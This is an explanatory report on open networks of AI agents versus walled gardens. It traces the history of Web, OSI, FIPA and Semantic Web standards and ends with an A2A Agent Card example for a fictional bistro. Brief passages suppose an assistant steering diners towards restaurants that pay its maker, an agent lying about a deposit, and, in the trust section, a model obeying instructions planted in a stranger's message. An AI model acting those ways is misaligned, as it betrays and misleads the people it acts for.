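# A web of agents: open networks of AI agents and the standards they would need

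## What is a web of agents?

A web of agents is a proposed open network where any AI agent may deal with any other and no single company or public body controls who takes part. An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions, such as booking or buying, as well as answering questions. An assistant agent acts for a person or a customer. A service agent works for a business or other provider and deals with customers or their agents. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) describes such a network alongside its main rival, the walled garden, a closed marketplace whose owner decides which agents may take part and on what terms. All ten authors worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has its own assistant, so they were partly writing about their employer's choices.

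### One table, booked three ways

A diner who wants a table for two at seven o'clock opens the restaurant's booking page in a browser, a program that fetches and displays web pages. The page's full address, its URL, includes the domain name the restaurant has registered. The domain name leads the browser to the right server, a computer that waits for requests and answers them. The browser and server exchange messages using HTTP, the Hypertext Transfer Protocol. A protocol is a set of rules for the form and order of messages between programs. The browser requests the page, the server returns it, the diner fills in a date, a time and a party size, and the browser sends those back in another request. Because both sides follow the same protocol, the restaurant doesn't have to approve the browser, and the people who built the browser don't have to know about the restaurant.

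The diner can also ask an agent to operate the same page. OpenTable's *Filling seats with smarter tech* gives a sample request to Operator, an early OpenAI agent of this type: "Book me a table for two at Beretta tonight at 7PM." *How would AI Agents change the Web platform?* (Hazaël-Massieux, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the user gives instructions to the language model and the model operates a browser, possibly on several sites for one task. It reads the page, picks a field, types, clicks, and reads the result. The server receives requests much like those a person's browser would send, and the page is still designed for people to read.

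In a web of agents, the diner's assistant agent finds the restaurant's service agent and messages it directly, without using a web page made for people. It asks for a table for two at seven, or half past if necessary, and says that one person is coeliac and that the diner will pay a deposit of up to £20. The service agent replies that seven is full, offers half past, and states the deposit and cancellation terms. If the offer falls within what the diner authorised, the assistant accepts it. Otherwise, the assistant checks with the diner. Granting an agent limited authority in this way is usually called delegation.

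Programs were using APIs to book restaurant tables with other programs long before language models existed. An API (application programming interface) is a set of requests that a server accepts from other programs and answers with data instead of a web page. Each API has its own commands, so a developer must write code to fit it. If the API has no field for a second acceptable time, the program cannot include one in its request.

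For now, AI assistants contact restaurants through whatever channel is available, including the telephone. Google's Gemini assistant can call a restaurant and, according to GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026), accept a later time if the brief the diner approved before the call allows it. It cannot give a card number, so the diner has to take over if the restaurant asks for a deposit. Restaurants have also begun to automate how they answer calls. *Loman AI integrates with OpenTable for restaurant phone reservations* (Saha, 2025) describes a voice agent that takes, changes and cancels bookings without staff. If Gemini called a restaurant that uses Loman, the two agents might manage to arrange a table, but synthetic speech over a channel meant for people is a strange way to connect two computers.

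### The comparison with browsers and websites

Rothschild and colleagues argue that if consumers and businesses fully own and manage their agents, the result could be a decentralised network in which any agent can join and transact with any other, as on the World Wide Web. Assistant agents would play a role similar to browsers, and service agents a role similar to websites.

The expected benefit is easier communication. Someone who wants a new tax preparer may stay with her current one to avoid explaining her finances again to a stranger. Online forms and voicemail menus have often just moved the work of communicating from the business to the customer. An assistant agent that already has the information could explain it to ten tax preparers as easily as to one, so she could switch with very little effort.

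The comparison between an assistant and a browser has some official support. In October 2026, the Technical Architecture Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that develops many of the Web's standards, published a note called *User Agents* (2026). It applies the term "user agent" to browsers and also to generative AI systems that perform actions on websites for a person. Under the note, such software owes its user protection, honesty and loyalty. Loyalty means putting the user's interests above those of the company that made the software. The note is not binding, and W3C's members have not endorsed it, but it gives a fair idea of what "the counterpart of a browser" would have to mean. For example, an assistant that steered diners towards restaurants that paid its maker would breach the duty of loyalty.

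The comparison with a browser is imperfect because a browser displays a page and leaves the decision to the person, while an assistant agent may choose the restaurant, agree to the terms and pay. A mistake or a deception therefore does more damage before anyone notices. Rothschild and colleagues accept that an open network would need many companies and governments to agree on standards, as well as dependable means of discovery (finding an agent that can do the job), trust and security.

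*WebAgents* (Fenoglio, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more literal browser for agents. This "agent-native browser" downloads a signed package containing an agent's workflows and skills, checks it, obtains authorisation, and runs it with the user's own choice of model, tools, permissions and budget. The provider publishes the program and may keep some services on its own server. Much of the restaurant's agent would therefore run on the diner's side, much as web pages already send small programs for the browser to run. In Rothschild and colleagues' design, the restaurant manages its own agent and the two sides exchange messages. Both designs count as open, but they would need rather different standards.

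### Saying anything, and dealing with anyone

Much of the argument in *The Agentic Economy* depends on distinguishing unscripted from unrestricted communication between agents. Communication is unscripted when agents can say anything to each other, without being limited to a form or fixed list of commands, and unrestricted when they are allowed to deal with anyone. Language models and better protocols make unscripted communication possible, but market structure and governance, rather than improvements in the models, determine whether it is unrestricted.

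Meta is the clearest example. In March 2025 it gave businesses with pages on Facebook and Instagram a free basic service agent, but only users of Meta's own platforms could reach it, as Rothschild and colleagues point out. Suppose a bistro has such an agent, and it can discuss the coeliac guest and the half-hour's leeway in ordinary English. A diner's assistant from another company can do the same. The two programs could settle the booking in seconds, but the assistant has no way to contact the bistro's agent.

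As of 2026, the reservation platform Resy lets ChatGPT users find and book its American restaurants without leaving the chat. Resy has also banned bots, according to InternetUA's *У Британії ШІ-боти телефонують у ресторани та бронюють столики* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian report. The motive is understandable, because a bot can reload a page thousands of times and grab every free table at once. But if the ban is as broad as the summary suggests, an assistant's access to a Resy table depends far more on whether its maker has an arrangement with Resy than on how fluent the assistant is.

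"Unrestricted" need not mean that a restaurant must serve every agent that calls. The same report has Dave Strauss, co-owner of the restaurant Bouchon Racine, asking a suspiciously smooth caller whether it was a bot. It confirmed that it was, and he told it never to ring again. Strauss was turning away a customer's agent at his own door. In a walled garden a third company makes that decision for restaurant and diner alike, including in cases where both would have been glad to deal. (Whether Strauss's counterpart on the Web should have the same freedom is a separate dispute, and a live one in the courts.)

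### Siloed agents and end-to-end agents

Rothschild and colleagues surveyed the agents available in 2025 and found that few could interact with other agents. Most were built either to talk to people or to imitate them.

A siloed service agent is a conversational front end to one company's products. Amazon's Rufus compares products and looks up a customer's past orders. Expedia's Romie assembles travel itineraries, drawing on the customer's emails and group chats. OpenTable's Concierge answers diners' questions about the roughly 60,000 restaurants on its network (OpenTable, 2025). These agents offer no interface to other agents, so a person must use each one directly. A siloed agent's incentives also align with the business that runs it, not with the consumer it appears to help, as Rothschild notes in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*. He was commenting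 on a paper by other economists, who call these "bowling shoe agents" (the customer borrows them on the premises) and contrast them with "bring-your-own-agent", which is roughly what this report calls an assistant agent.

An end-to-end agent works across different businesses. It gathers information from many sources, navigates business websites and completes simple tasks, such as making a reservation or ordering food, largely by simulating a person who points and clicks. Operator was an example. Rothschild and colleagues say this gives only the illusion of an assistant and a service agent working together, since nothing on the business's side can answer a question. The agent can request only what the web form allows. For example, a caterer who will cook almost anything may have a contact form with boxes for a name and a message, and even an agent that filled it in perfectly would have to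 wait days for a person to follow up.

The other weakness is that many businesses do not want agents visiting their sites. A site funded by advertising earns nothing from an agent that ignores the ads. Rothschild thinks the practice is too noisy and adversarial to last as the main way for agents to do business. He and his colleagues expect agents that deal directly with one another to replace both siloed and end-to-end agents.

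Eighteen months later, that forecast had come only partly true. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reports that Muse, Meta's personal agent, reached Britain on 24 November 2026 with OpenTable among its partners. Meta has deals with Marks & Spencer, easyJet and others that make their apps and websites easier for Muse to use. InternetUA adds that where a company has no app for Muse to work with, Muse goes to the company's website, so it still falls back on pointing and clicking. British restaurateurs complain of trouble with automated bookings from Muse and other software, but nobody has published industry-wide figures.

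The services that have grown in the meantime fit neither category well. ChatGPT now takes restaurant bookings through three partners, Yelp, Resy and OpenTable, according to Android Authority. With OpenTable, the chat displays the free times and the user picks one to start the booking. Diners who book through Yelp must go to Yelp to change the reservation. The OpenTable option opened on 10 August 2026. It accounted for 190,000 seated diners in September, according to the parent company's earnings call, cited in EconoTimes' *OpenTable’s ChatGPT Integration Accounted for 190,000 Seated Covers in September* (2026). The parent's chief executive called it one of OpenTable's fastest-growing channels, from a small base. ChatGPT can access the booking data directly because two companies agreed to connect their products.

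### The walled garden

If that arrangement grew to include thousands of businesses and one company decided which could join, it would be a walled garden. Rothschild and colleagues compare it with today's app stores and think that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta are well placed to build one, since each already has an assistant and very many users. OpenAI and Anthropic could build their own. A company might give its assistant away and limit which service agents the assistant can reach.

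Walled gardens have advantages, many of which Rothschild and colleagues point out themselves. The owner can screen out fraudulent or shoddy service agents, make the remaining ones easy to find and rate, and insure users against an agent's mistakes. A restaurant might well prefer a walled garden. In the InternetUA summary, a restaurant concierge complains that a booking through an app doesn't tell the restaurant who is coming, or whether anyone will come at all. The owner of a walled garden could expel an assistant whose users keep failing to appear. No one could expel it from an entire open network, so each restaurant would have to protect itself or pay someone to do it. Rothschild, who favours the open network, concedes that walled gardens remain the status quo because they carry less risk for the main parties.

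He and his colleagues contrast this with the prospect of a few owners who could take a large share of the profits and slow down everyone else's inventions. They also mention a more everyday nuisance. A person might have one assistant for work and another for private life, in separate walled gardens, and neither could see that a client dinner clashes with a school play.

Usage of the term "walled garden" varies. Microsoft's *Opening digital markets so AI can shop — and negotiate — for you*, an article about the same research, gives the chat agent on an airline's website as an example. By the definitions above, that is a siloed service agent, because it serves only one business. The difference matters for policy because the owner of a marketplace has far more power over other firms than an airline whose agent answers only for the airline itself.

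### Two meanings of "agentic web"

Much of the technical literature uses "agentic web" for what Rothschild and colleagues call a "web of agents", but "agentic web" also has a second meaning that has little to do with agents talking to each other. A draft from a W3C Community Group uses the first meaning. It predicts that personal agents will connect directly with companies' agents, and argues that pages made for people suit AI badly because models handle structured data and explicit function calls better than page layouts that can change.

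Google's *WebMCP is available for early preview* (2026) uses the same phrase for agents that act on ordinary websites. WebMCP is a proposed standard that lets a page declare what its forms and buttons do, so that an agent in the browser doesn't have to guess. One demonstration is a booking form for a fictional bistro. According to Google's developer documentation (2026), the design is mainly for a browser with a person present, and an agent has to visit a site to learn whether it offers such tools. WebMCP makes the second way of booking a table more reliable, but the agent still deals with a website rather than a service agent.

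Some papers use the phrase both for agents that deal with each other and for agents that use ordinary websites. The definition in *Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) includes "continuous agent-to-agent interaction", but the agent in the paper's flight-booking example also reads webpages and calls APIs. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (de Santana and Cortiz, 2026) adopts much the same definition, then tests combinations of models, protocols and software frameworks on 300 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks that people do on ordinary websites. The results may help a developer choose tools, but they are weak evidence about whether a diner's agent could reach an agreement with a stranger's restaurant agent, because the tasks did not require one.

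*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) advises caution with the phrase and treats it as a metaphor for where development is heading. It considers the most defensible near-term version to be a web where agents use and provide services under explicit governance, well short of fully autonomous commerce between machines. This report uses the narrower term "web of agents" for the open network in which assistant agents deal with service agents, whether or not a human could read the page.

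## How did the Web come to share one set of standards, and why did earlier agent networks fail to?

Supporters of a web of agents hope it will develop as the Web did. In the early 1990s, strangers in many countries set up web servers, wrote browsers and linked to one another's pages without asking permission, and most of what they built worked together. In the same decade, researchers began building open networks of software agents, with good funding and far more detailed standards, but hardly anyone outside their laboratories used the results.

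### A protocol that fits on a page

Tim Berners-Lee proposed the Web in 1989 at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Physicists there kept almost everything on computers, but the computers, networks and file formats were incompatible. In his design, everyone would share three things: a universal form of address (now the URL), a protocol for fetching what is at an address (HTTP), and a format for pages, Hypertext Markup Language (HTML). Systems made by different parties need shared specifications to work together without custom integration, which is called interoperability, but Berners-Lee (1996) explained in *The World Wide Web* that every such specification also restricts what people can build. He therefore specified as little as possible and kept the parts independent, so that people could replace one without disturbing the others.

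Berners-Lee's original definition of HTTP is about a page long. The browser connects to the server and sends the word GET, a space and the address of a document. The server sends the document and closes the connection, and it doesn't need to store anything about the request afterwards. If something goes wrong, the server sends an explanation in ordinary words, which a program can't tell apart from the page it asked for. That would be a serious defect in most protocols, but it did little harm on the Web because a person was reading the screen.

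Berners-Lee also left out the central database of links that earlier hypertext systems usually had. Such a database deletes the links to a document when the document is deleted. Without it, links go dead, but an author can link to any page in the world without consulting its owner. Berners-Lee called this the principal compromise in the design and credited it with letting the Web grow. Nobody had to register a server with a central authority either. The new addresses could also point to files on older systems, so an organisation could join without converting its existing files.

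He considered this light touch a major factor in the Web's adoption. He isn't a neutral source, and small specifications can't fully explain the Web's success, because its main rival was at least as simple.

### Gopher's fee and CERN's release

That rival was Gopher, which a small team at the University of Minnesota released in 1991. Gopher showed the user a menu, and each item led to a text, a search or another menu, possibly on a computer in another country. When both teams presented their systems to Internet engineers in San Diego in March 1992, Gopher already had a following and the Web did not seem especially promising to the audience, according to MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* (2016).

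Early in 1993 the university announced that for-profit users would have to pay a licence fee of hundreds or thousands of dollars, depending on the business. It introduced the fee because six people were maintaining software for much of the Internet, without extra funding, while still answering the university's computer helpline. But many users had contributed code for free, and they felt betrayed.

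On 30 April 1993 CERN did the opposite and put the Web's basic browser, basic server and shared code library in the public domain, giving up all intellectual property rights in them. According to CERN Courier's *CERN's ultimate act of openness* (2019), the aim was to encourage compatibility and common standards in networking.

Berners-Lee later gave the contrast great weight. In a passage from his memoir, reproduced in FOLDOC's *gopher* (2001), he argues that the announcement alone made Gopher too risky for companies, even if the university never collected a dollar. Meshed Insights' *WWW* (2013), a first-hand account by someone who was publishing information online for IBM at the time, gives some support for this. He recalls that his project considered Gopher but stayed with the Web, partly because Gopher was more complicated and partly for fear of needing a licence.

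Gopher traffic grew by 997% in 1993, the year of the fee, while Web traffic grew by 341,634%. But the Web started from a very small base, with 0.002% of the traffic on the Internet's backbone at the beginning of that year, according to Lee's *Where Have all the Gophers Gone?*. In September Gopher was still ahead, ranking tenth among sources of traffic while the Web ranked sixteenth. Traffic counts also overstate the Web's popularity relative to Gopher's, since one page with pictures generates many more requests than one Gopher menu. The Web pulled far ahead only around the middle of 1994.

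By then people had Mosaic, a browser from the University of Illinois that showed images within the text. It could also read Gopher servers, so Gopher users could switch without losing access to them. Lee rejects any single explanation and also cites CERN's international standing, the faintly comic name "Gopher", and the Minnesota team's habit of making technical decisions themselves when outsiders could have shared the work.

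The load on the first web server grew about tenfold a year from 1991 to 1994, so steadily that Berners-Lee could not pick out any date as more significant than another. The load did not jump in the spring of 1993, when CERN made its release, although CERN credits the release with an immediate effect on the Web's spread. One server's load is a crude measure of that spread. The release probably mattered most to companies deciding what to build on, and their products took longer to appear.

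The drawback of giving up every right was that a company could turn the code into a closed product. CERN kept the copyright to the next version of its server, released in November 1994, and granted everyone a permanent free licence, as CERN's *Licensing the Web* describes.

### OSI against TCP/IP

The Web ran on the Internet, whose own standards had only just prevailed. Those standards, the Transmission Control Protocol and Internet Protocol (TCP/IP), let computers on different networks exchange data in small packets. Through the 1980s, most governments and large computer companies expected a rival set of standards, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), to do that job.

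OSI started in 1977, when British industry representatives took a proposal to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They wanted to make computers from different manufacturers work together and to loosen the hold of IBM and the telephone monopolies. IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* describes how the committee divided communication into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to applications such as email at the top, so that separate groups could write standards for each. Every standard had to pass through four formal stages. The telephone engineers wanted the network to set up a path before any data moved, while the computer engineers wanted to send each packet independently. The committee ended the argument by including both methods.

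OSI had almost total official support. In 1988 the US Department of Commerce ordered that computers bought by federal agencies after August 1990 use OSI, although the Defense Department had paid for TCP/IP. Elsewhere, according to Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost every government opposed the Internet's protocols, which they saw as non-standard American technology. But OSI developed slowly. In 1989 one of its own advocates, Brian Carpenter, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and got a standing ovation. Equipment makers also had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards from ISO, one at a time, while anyone could implement TCP/IP for free.

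TCP/IP also had government backing, which suggests that governments need not keep out of standards. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems. On 1 January 1983 it stopped supporting the older protocol on its network, which forced its contractors to switch. That mandate worked, and the obvious difference is that ARPA was requiring people to use software that already ran. TCP/IP's early users then attracted more users. Chiappa (2013), an engineer who lived through the period, replies to the IEEE Spectrum history in *OSI*. He thinks the history gives too much attention to committees and too little to TCP/IP's existing users, since a network is worth more when there are more people on it to reach.

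OSI's process was in one sense more open than the Internet's. Any interested party had a right to take part, including IBM, whose delegates skilfully steered the work to suit the company. The Internet's designers were a small and fairly closed group. The historian Andrew Russell argues that they had only one customer to satisfy, the US Defense Department, in a summary quoted in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026). They produced a standard that everyone could use, while few people used OSI's.

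The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the Internet's standards, has a motto that describes how it works. In 1992 Dave Clark told its members that they rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains what the motto requires. "Running code" means that working products count for more than theoretical designs. "Rough consensus" means that a working group has considered and answered every technical objection, even if the objector remains unhappy. A good chair therefore asks whether anyone can't live with a proposal, and why, rather than whether everyone likes it. A hundred people in favour may fall short of consensus if five opponents have raised a flaw that nobody has answered. Resnick wrote this down partly because participants were drifting back towards counting heads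 and trading favours.

The IETF had its own dispute over OSI that year. The Internet was outgrowing its address system, and some of its leaders recommended considering an OSI protocol as the replacement. The engineers revolted and removed them. IEEE Spectrum attributes the revolt to prejudice against anything from OSI. In *OSI*, Crocker (2013), who sat on the IETF's steering group, calls that a gross mischaracterisation. Crocker says the OSI protocol had a fair chance, and people were angry that a board had picked it before the community finished comparing the candidates. The IETF defined its own replacement, IPv6, in 1996. Seventeen years later it carried about 1% of Internet traffic, which suggests how hard it is to change a basic protocol once everyone depends on it.

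### Browser makers and W3C

From 1992, people in the industry worried that incompatible versions would split the Web. This worry led to the founding of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) in 1994 as a forum where competing companies could agree on Web specifications.

Competition came anyway in the "browser wars" of the later 1990s, when Netscape and then Microsoft added their own extensions to HTML, so a page written for one company's browser might not work properly in the other's. Servers began checking each visiting browser's name and version against a list and sending the better pages only to those on it. Makers of new browsers responded by having them identify themselves as well-known ones. Berners-Lee called the checking "deplorable" because it put newcomers at a disadvantage. Servers could easily treat a new company's assistant agent the same way. Lee thinks the Web survived this splintering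 because it already had a large base of users and developers. Gopher had splintered too early, when a team in Iowa built its own version, called Panda, and contributed nothing back.

Patents were a less visible threat. CERN had given up its own rights, but a company could still hold a patent on a technique that a later standard required. In 2001 some of W3C's constituents pressed it to accept standards that carried royalties, which infuriated free-software developers, as The Register's *Berners Lee* (2001) reported. W3C decided against royalties in May 2003. The policy's stated goal, in the version published by W3C (2004), is that anyone can implement W3C's finished standards royalty-free. Weitzner (2003), who edited the policy, wrote in *W3C approves patent policy for royalty-free standards* that he knew of no earlier standards body that had made this commitment. It came ten years after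 CERN's release. Luckily, the Web had by then become a commercial success without it.

W3C was less successful at keeping control of HTML. It planned to move the Web to XHTML, a stricter variant. In 2004, developers from several browser makers, impatient with that plan and with W3C's pace, formed a rival group called WHATWG, according to Catalin Cimpanu's report *Browser Vendors Win War With W3C* (2019). Their work became HTML5. W3C joined them in 2006, closed its XHTML 2 group in 2009, and split from them again in 2012, according to Pulse 2.0's *W3C And WHATWG Agree To Collaborate On A Single Version Of HTML* (2019).

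The decisive dispute came in April 2018, when Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all opposed W3C's new version of the DOM, the standard that governs how programs read and change a web page. Although W3C had hundreds of other members, the version did not advance, and no browser implements it, as *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards* recounts. In 2019 W3C agreed that WHATWG would maintain both the HTML and DOM standards. W3C now directs readers to WHATWG's text as the only current standard for HTML.

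A preference for running code gives power to whoever ships the code. In the early 1990s, six people in Minneapolis or a student in Illinois could have that power, but by 2018 four organisations held it.

### KQML and FIPA

Berners-Lee could rely on people to understand what a web page meant. In the agent networks designed in the 1990s, the messages were read by programs, which could not yet make sense of ordinary language. The standards for these networks therefore had to define what a message meant as well as how to send it.

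The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), from the mid-1990s, gave agents a common message format. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards group founded in 1996, followed it with a more exact Agent Communication Language. Both borrow from the philosophy of language the idea that to say something is to do something, such as ask, promise or refuse. Here is a simplified FIPA message, with invented names, that asks for the table for two from the previous section:

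```
(request
  :sender    (agent-identifier :name diner-assistant)
  :receiver  (set (agent-identifier :name bistro))
  :content   "((action (agent-identifier :name bistro)
                (reserve-table :guests 2 :time 1900)))"
  :language  fipa-sl
  :ontology  restaurant-booking
  :protocol  fipa-request)
```

The first word gives the type of act. FIPA defined a fixed list of these, including *request*, *inform*, *agree* and *refuse*. The content is the action that the diner's agent wants, and the language field names the formal notation it is written in. The protocol field names the expected course of the conversation, here a request that the other side accepts or declines and then reports on.

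The ontology field caused the most trouble. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines the things agents can talk about and how they relate. If the bistro's agent has the "restaurant-booking" ontology, it can interpret *reserve-table* and recognise *guests* as a number of people. If its ontology calls the same idea *seating* and the size of the party *covers*, it can read the envelope but can't interpret the request. FIPA standardised the envelope, but somebody still had to write a vocabulary for each trade, such as restaurants, dentistry or freight, and get every business in that trade to adopt it.

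FIPA also tried to define the acts themselves, using a logic of beliefs and intentions. Roughly, an agent may *inform* another of something only if it believes the thing is true and thinks the other doesn't already know it. The intended effect is that the other comes to believe it. This definition is precise, but a restaurant can't check what a stranger's software believes, so it can't tell from a message whether an agent is breaking the rule by lying about a deposit.

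Developers did try FIPA's standards in practice. JADE, a free toolkit released in 2000, let them build agents to FIPA's rules, and a project called Agentcities began linking agent platforms around the world in 2001. Petrova, Bliznioukov and colleagues (2025), in *From Semantic Web and MAS to Agentic AI*, report that even agents that followed the standards needed further agreements before independently built ones could work together. They also blame FIPA's complexity and its poor fit with the Web. FIPA's agents had to keep track of long conversations, while a web server can handle each request without any record of earlier ones.

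### The Semantic Web and the service directories

In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila proposed putting the shared vocabulary on the Web itself. In their best-known example, personal agents arrange a medical appointment by combining data from several sources. This would require websites to publish facts in a form programs could process, alongside the text for people. One W3C standard, RDF, expresses each fact as a subject, a relation and an object: *Bistro – accepts-parties-up-to – 8*. Another, OWL, defines the terms, so a program can work out that a bistro is a kind of restaurant and that whatever is true of all restaurants is true of a bistro.

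Five years later, Berners-Lee and his colleagues admitted that the idea "remains largely unrealized". Petrova and colleagues give several reasons. Logical inference was slow at the scale of the Web, and formal logic works badly on real pages, which contradict each other, omit information and sometimes contain deliberate falsehoods. Weak economic incentives were a bigger problem. A restaurant that annotated its menu had to do the work upfront but would benefit only if diners had agents that could use the annotations, and nobody had much reason to build those agents until many restaurants had annotated their menus. The parts that did spread are consistent with this explanation. Many sites now use the Schema.org vocabulary to mark up events, places and products, which can get them a richer entry in search results even if nobody builds agents to use the markup.

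Large software companies instead standardised how business systems call one another. A company would describe its service in WSDL, the Web Services Description Language, listing the available operations and the exact format of their inputs and outputs. It would then publish its contact details, its business category and a link to the description in a directory that followed a standard called UDDI. A customer's system would search the directory, fetch the description and call the service.

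IBM, Microsoft and SAP ran public UDDI directories. All of them appear to have shut before 2010, according to *On the Historic Roots of Agentic AI in Semantic Web Services* (Polleres, Bauer and colleagues, 2026). WSDL was useful to programmers, and some regulated industries still use it, but it gave little help to an agent working alone. A WSDL description could specify that a booking service takes a date and returns a number, but not whether calling the service would commit the customer to a £20 deposit.

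OWL-S, which its designers submitted to W3C in 2004, was meant to supply what was missing. An OWL-S description lists a service's inputs and outputs, the conditions that must hold before it runs, and its effects. With enough of these descriptions, a program could find a suitable service and chain several together to reach a goal. Writing them took expert labour, so few people did it, and with few descriptions to work on, the software for using them stayed at the prototype stage. Work on OWL-S stopped around 2008. Axel Polleres knows this history first-hand because he helped write a competing framework.

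Business software can combine services in two ways. In orchestration, one program is in charge and calls the others. In choreography, the services deal with each other as equals. The industry finished a standard for orchestration, BPEL, in 2007, and companies sold products based on it. The W3C's work on choreography reached a candidate standard in 2005 and stopped there. That failure bears directly on agents because a diner's assistant and a restaurant's agent each have their own interests, and neither is in charge of the other.

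### What language models change

Earlier systems needed someone to encode meaning in the data or the messages. Petrova and colleagues argue that language models have learned enough about meaning from ordinary text to work without that, so agents no longer need the laborious annotation that held the Semantic Web back.

This is largely right for reading messages. A language model doesn't need an ontology to know that "covers", "guests" and "party of two" can mean the same thing in a restaurant. Describing a service also takes far less work now, since a paragraph of plain English will do and most businesses already have one on their website. Two newer protocols take advantage of this by combining descriptions in ordinary language with a formal outline of the data. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, connects an agent to tools and data, and A2A, or Agent2Agent, passes tasks between agents.

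Polleres and colleagues accept that models have automated much that was out of reach before, including translation between message formats. But they object that plain-language descriptions are ambiguous, and that when a model chooses among several similar services, or silently converts one party's terms into another's, no one can easily inspect or correct the decision. They report no experiment, so it is hard to know how often such misunderstandings would happen with current models. One could arise if the bistro's agent asks for "a £20 deposit, refundable up to 24 hours before" and the diner's agent accepts, but one of them takes it to mean £20 for the table and the other £20 a head. Although both agents are fluent, neither has any reason to ask. With an ontology, somebody would have had to decide in advance whether a deposit applies to the table or to each person.

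The remedy need not be an ontology of everything. The two sides could fix the meaning of the few terms that cost money, such as the price, currency, deadline and what counts as acceptance, and leave the rest to conversation. (How short that list could be is the subject of a later section.)

Vocabulary was also probably never the only obstacle. Petrova and colleagues give two diagnoses that are hard to reconcile. In one place they write that the main bottleneck was agents that could not reason well enough to be worth using. In another they blame the missing data and specifically rule out the agent technology. Models help with both problems. They help much less with a third cause given in the same survey, the lack of a business reason to take part. A restaurant, for example, can now describe itself to agents for almost nothing, but it may still not want them as customers.

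Earlier agent networks also lacked trust. In 1996, five years before the *Scientific American* article, Berners-Lee wrote that progress would be very limited without a "web of trust" to let programs act on a user's behalf. A model's ability to understand a stranger's message doesn't guarantee that the stranger is honest. That ability may even add a risk, because a program that follows plain English can also follow instructions that someone has planted in the message.

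### How far the Web comparison holds

Several lessons apply fairly well to a web of agents. The protocols that spread were small, free and already working, and people could adopt them gradually. Gradual adoption should be easier for a web of agents, because an assistant that finds no service agent can fall back on the restaurant's website or the telephone. Unlike the first site to publish OWL-S descriptions, the first business to open its agent to outsiders would not have to wait for everyone else.

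The comparison is weakest for payments. An agent that requests the same restaurant table twice may make two bookings and pay two deposits, whereas requesting a page twice under the first version of HTTP did no harm, and a dead link wasted a click at worst. The Web added payments only after it had spread as a way to read things, and in 1996 Berners-Lee still described payment as a jumble of competing proposals. Agents could also begin with questions about opening hours and allergens and leave deposits for later, but their makers seem to want payments sooner.

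Agent networks are also starting under different conditions from the Web. CERN had no browser business to protect when it gave the Web away, and the managers of the Internet's American backbone did not allow commercial traffic on it until 1992. The large firms now building agents have a lot to protect. In that respect OSI may be the closer precedent, since IBM and the telephone companies took part from the first meeting and had revenues to defend. But today's large firms have released working protocols, while OSI's committees spent years on protocols that existed only on paper.

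The same history also provides a good argument for closed marketplaces. The owner of one can decide that "deposit" means a sum per table and make every restaurant accept the definition. The owner can also require proper descriptions as a condition of entry, and businesses will write them to reach the customers already there, an incentive the Semantic Web lacked. The owner can fund the directory for as long as the marketplace is profitable. Polleres and colleagues observe that the best-developed systems, from the old web services to recent agents, have tended to put someone in charge. The Web is the major exception, but its designers had an easier task because they only had to deliver pages to people.

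Even the Web has become less open over time. Anyone can still put up a website without permission, but a few companies now own the browsers, search engines, social networks and app stores that most people use to reach websites. This is partly a result of the original design. Berners-Lee left out a central catalogue so that the Web could grow, but once it had grown, people needed one to find things. Search companies built the catalogue, and the one that did it best gained great influence over which sites people see. Open standards did not prevent this, and an open protocol for agents might not either. A bistro could make its agent available to everyone and still depend on the two or three assistants that most diners use.

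## How does one agent hand work to another?

If the bistro opens its agent to everyone, a stranger's assistant must be able to learn what the agent offers, ask for a table, and track the request until it ends in a booking or a refusal. A2A, which Google released in April 2025, sets rules for these steps. The bistro is fictional, but its messages follow version 1.0 of the A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*.

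### Reading the Agent Card

Suppose the assistant already knows the bistro's domain name. (How it would find the right restaurant is the subject of a later section.) It requests a file from a well-known address, a fixed path on the domain where programs look for that file: `https://bistro.example/.well-known/agent-card.json`. The file is the Agent Card. It is in JSON, a text format that gives each value a label:

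```
{
  "name": "Bistro Reservations",
  "description": "Books, changes and cancels tables.",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "https://bistro.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0" } ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false, "pushNotifications": true },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "diner": { "openIdConnectSecurityScheme": {
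      "openIdConnectUrl":
        "https://login.example/.well-known/openid-configuration" } } },
  "securityRequirements": [
    { "schemes": { "diner": { "list": ["openid"] } } } ],
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json"],
  "skills": [
    { "id": "reserve",
      "name": "Reserve a table",
      "description": "Tables for one to eight. Can advise on allergies.",
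      "tags": ["restaurant", "booking"],
      "examples": ["Dinner for four on Sunday, one vegan"] } ]
}
```

The assistant's language model reads the entries under `skills` to judge whether this agent can help. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* compares the examples in those entries to product copy, because another agent may read them before deciding where to send work. `supportedInterfaces` gives the address for messages, the version of A2A, and the technical form of the messages. A2A has three official forms, which must all offer the same functions. A card lists the ones its agent supports in order of preference. `capabilities` shows which optional features the agent supports. This bistro's agent can notify the assistant when something changes but can't stream updates over an open connection.

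All of this is the bistro's description of itself. The owner may add a digital signature, which lets the assistant check who signed the card and whether anyone has altered it since, but the owner can still exaggerate on a signed card.

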